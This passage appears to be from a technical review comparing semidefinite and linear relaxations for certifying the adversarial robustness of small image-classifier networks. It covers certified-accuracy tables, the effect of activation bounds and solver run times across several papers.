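Batten and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, without adversarial examples, and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.05. At ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the basic SDP took longer than the LP and certified fewer images, which they attribute to its looseness on single neurons. The SDP with triangle cuts certified more images than either the LP or the basic SDP.

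The same paper tested four deeper networks with perturbations of 0.026 for width 100 and 0.015 for width 200, which earlier work had called challenging. The first number in a name such as 6×100 includes the output layer, so this network has five hidden layers of 100 neurons. The figures for kPoly and OptC2V, the two linear methods whose relaxations are tighter than the triangle relaxation, come from earlier papers.

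| Network | Attack | LP | kPoly | OptC2V | SDP with triangle cuts | Same SDP, fewer links between layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×100 | 91% | 21% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 75% | 24% |
| 9×100 | 86% | 18% | 36.9% | 38.4% | 35% | 18% |
| 6×200 | 96% | 30% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 92% | 33% |
| 9×200 | 91% | 27% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 42% | 27% |

The SDP is far ahead on the two shallower networks and behind on the two deeper ones. On 9×200 it trails OptC2V by 11 points, although Batten and colleagues call it competitive on the deeper pair. With three more layers, the SDP's results fell by 40 to 50 points, while kPoly's fell by 7 and the attack limit by 5. This is consistent with the relaxation loosening over several layers, but some of the drop may instead be due to solver failure, which Ueda and colleagues later found to be common in deep networks.

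The last column shows that nearly all of the SDP's gain over the LP depends on passing products of activations from one layer to the next. The full layer-by-layer SDP requires neighbouring matrices to agree on all the entries they share. A faster version, FastSDP, requires them to agree only on the activations, not on their products. FastSDP is never looser than the LP, but on the deep networks it certified at most 3 more images out of 100 than the LP did.

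The comparison with kPoly and OptC2V is only approximate. Batten and colleagues ran their own methods on the first 100 test images, but some figures in the table, such as 44.1%, cannot come from 100 images. A difference of one or two points, as on 9×100, is too small to show which method is better.

They also reran SDP-FO. It certified 64% on the gradient-regularised network, compared with the 85.2% its developers had reported, and nothing on the four deep networks before reaching its iteration limit. They attributed these results to the solver's high sensitivity to settings such as step sizes. The two SDPs have the same optimum, so the 21-point gap on the gradient-regularised network comes from how well the relaxation was solved, apart from differences in the sample and activation bounds.

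### Product cuts and branch-and-bound (2022)

Lan and colleagues added the strongest-weighted 10% and then 20% of their product cuts between layers, again on the first 100 images. They took activation bounds either from interval arithmetic or from symbolic propagation, which passes linear expressions in the inputs from layer to layer and so keeps some of the dependence between neurons. Certified accuracy was:

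| SDP | Activation bounds | 6×100 | 9×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle cuts | Interval | 60% | 22% |
| Triangle cuts | Symbolic | 75% | 35% |
| Triangle and product cuts | Interval | 82% | 56% |
| Triangle and product cuts | Symbolic | 90% | 70% |

With interval bounds, the product cuts add 22 points on the first network and 34 on the second. With the product cuts in place, symbolic bounds add another 8 points on the first and 14 on the second. So on these two networks the relaxation adds more than the activation bounds, and each adds more in the deeper network.

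The second row is less reliable than the others because Lan and colleagues copied it from the earlier paper. For the gradient-regularised network, they list 80% for triangle cuts with interval bounds and a copied figure of 84% with symbolic bounds. That network has one hidden layer, so both kinds of bounds are exact and therefore equal. The difference of four images must have another cause, perhaps the implementation. With product cuts, which they ran themselves, both kinds of bounds gave 84%.

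The strongest competing method was β-CROWN, which combines fast linear bounds with branch-and-bound. Lan and colleagues quote figures for it of 69.9% on the 6×100 network and 62.0% on the 9×100 network. Their SDP with symbolic bounds scores 20 points higher on the first network and 8 points higher on the second. With interval bounds instead, the SDP scores 56% on the second network, which is lower than β-CROWN.

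The β-CROWN figures come from another paper and cannot have been measured on the same 100 images. With 100 images, a certified accuracy of 70% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so only the lead on the 6×100 network is clear. Branch-and-bound also keeps improving its bounds as it runs, so its certified accuracy depends on the time limit and the hardware.

Two much larger networks, called 8×1024, have seven hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Their training minimised a combination of CROWN and interval bounds:

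| Method | Trained and tested at ε = 0.1 | Trained and tested at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 89% | 26% |
| SDP with product cuts | 82% | 26% |
| Interval arithmetic | 80% | 22% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 67% | 7% |
| LP | 0% | 0% |

Lan and colleagues summarise the first column as an improvement from 0% to 82%. But they gave the LP interval activation bounds, and with those bounds the triangle constraints imply every range that interval arithmetic computes. The LP therefore certifies every image that interval arithmetic certifies, which should be about 80%. The reported 0% must come from a failure in the LP solver or its implementation, or from a difference in the input sets. On these networks, the SDP improves on interval arithmetic by 2 points in one case and 4 in the other, and interval arithmetic takes almost no computation. Training for interval bounds had left little room for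 improvement, although the SDP did reach the attack limit at ε = 0.3.

### One network under several activation bounds

The adversarially trained network from 2018 appears in all four papers, so its results show the effect of activation bounds over a longer stretch:

| Source | Activation bounds | LP | SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Interval | 0% | 82% (basic) |
| Dathathri and colleagues | CROWN | 26.6% | 91.0% (basic) |
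| Batten and colleagues | Symbolic | 65% | 91% (triangle cuts) |
| Lan and colleagues | Interval | – | 88% (product cuts) |
| Lan and colleagues | Symbolic | – | 94% (product cuts) |

(The table lists CROWN as the source of the SDP's bounds. The LP in that row may have used others.)

The share of images certified rose by 65 points for the LP and by 9 for the basic SDP. The 2018 comparison, in which the LP left 100% of the images uncertified and the SDP 18%, therefore made the LP look much worse than it has to be on this network. With good activation bounds, the triangle cuts hardly seem to matter to the SDP, which certifies 91% with or without them. With the product cuts it certifies 94%, the upper limit set by attacks on those 100 images.

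The SDP's rise to 91% is also evidence against the suspicion that stronger attacks would break many of the uncertified images. If 91% are provably robust, at most 9% are vulnerable, and the 2018 attack had already found 9%. The gap in 2018 therefore came almost entirely from the relaxation and its bounds.

Activation bounds do not explain all the differences between the papers. On the gradient-regularised network, the LP certified 3% in 2018, 39.5% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. That network has one hidden layer, so all three papers should have had the same exact bounds, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. One possible cause is the input set. In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues let every pixel move by ε in both directions. If the later papers also kept pixel values between 0 and 1, the black background of a digit could only become brighter, which would make the input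 set much smaller. A smaller input set would also explain part of the improvement on the adversarially trained network.

The SDP's rise from 80% to 85.2% on the gradient-regularised network may also be due to new bounds on the last hidden layer. Dathathri and colleagues rescale every activation to lie between −1 and 1 and limit its square to 1, including in that layer. The original SDP has no bound there, and adding one removes the false output of inactive neurons.

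### Run times

All the interior-point results use MOSEK, but times for the same problem vary widely between papers. The table gives seconds per image. Batten and colleagues averaged the basic SDP's time over three images, and Lan and colleagues estimated all their times from five images.

| Network | Basic SDP, Batten | Triangle cuts, Batten | Basic SDP, Lan | Triangle cuts, Lan | Product cuts, Lan |
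|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 3,974 | 160 | 12,079 | 2,164 | 3,622 |
| LP-trained | 2,453 | 12 | 50,733 | 145 | 159 |
| Gradient-regularised | 17,726 | 3,392 | 43,156 | 4,373 | 11,141 |
| 6×100 | 2,456 | 545 | 6,760 | 1,900 | 3,297 |
| 9×100 | 2,386 | 470 | 11,899 | 7,119 | 10,800 |

Running times are only worth comparing within the same paper. On the LP-trained network, the basic SDP took 41 minutes in one paper and 14 hours in the other. Raghunathan and colleagues had reported an average of 25 minutes for the SDP over their networks on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the LP.

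Within each paper, the SDP with triangle cuts is faster than the basic SDP even though it has more constraints. The speed comes from deleting inactive neurons and splitting the matrix by layers. This also explains why training affects the time so strongly. With triangle cuts, the LP-trained network took 12 seconds and the gradient-regularised network almost an hour, although they have the same number of neurons. The two 8×1024 networks, with over 7,000 hidden neurons each, took 5,883 and 761 seconds with product cuts, less time than the 9×100 network, which has 800 hidden neurons. Presumably most of the neurons in the larger networks were inactive.

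Better activation bounds therefore also save time, because they prove more neurons inactive. Lan and colleagues measured their times with interval bounds, which is probably one reason their triangle-cut SDP was slower. They name two other reasons: they did not use the earlier paper's software for balancing the sizes of the matrices or its software for preparing the problem for the solver.

Product cuts on 9×100 took three hours per image, so 100 images would take 12 days on one machine. Batten and colleagues quote 2 to 8 minutes per image for kPoly and 2 to 58 minutes for OptC2V, on other machines. SDP-FO took at most 15 minutes on a fully connected network and 3 hours on a convolutional one, using a graphics processor.

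### Accuracy and network size in 2026

In their 2025 paper on SDP-CROWN, Chiu and colleagues call linear bound propagation the dominant approach to verification and note that many top entries in the yearly verification competition rely on it. Linear bound propagation suits the maximum norm because the permitted inputs already form a box.

β-CROWN has also had successors: GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and a 2025 method, Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to shrink the regions that branch-and-bound still has to search. The four papers above predate all three, so the SDP's lead over β-CROWN on 6×100 does not carry over to current verifiers. The most favourable setting for an SDP is probably a large perturbation. According to Chiu and colleagues in their 2026 work on affine images, branch-and-bound usually becomes less effective as the perturbation grows, because the number of unstable neurons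 rises quickly and the linear relaxation loosens.

Linear methods scale to networks with millions of neurons, while Chiu and colleagues consider full SDPs impractical above about 10,000. SDP-FO did run on networks with 20,000 neurons, but it took hours per image and left wide gaps.

Deeper networks are also harder to verify because an SDP relaxation needs good activation bounds, and computing those bounds with SDPs is too slow. For the 6×100 network, computing the margins for one image takes nine SDPs, and tightening both bounds of every neuron after the first hidden layer would take another 800. A verifier therefore has to get its activation bounds from a faster linear method, and those bounds get looser with every layer.

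Recent work on semidefinite bounds has partly moved away from this setting. The published tests of SDP-CROWN and its 2026 affine-image successor use Euclidean perturbations. The successor also has a maximum-norm version, but the 2026 paper does not test it. The doubly non-negative relaxation was tested for tightness only on random networks with two inputs.
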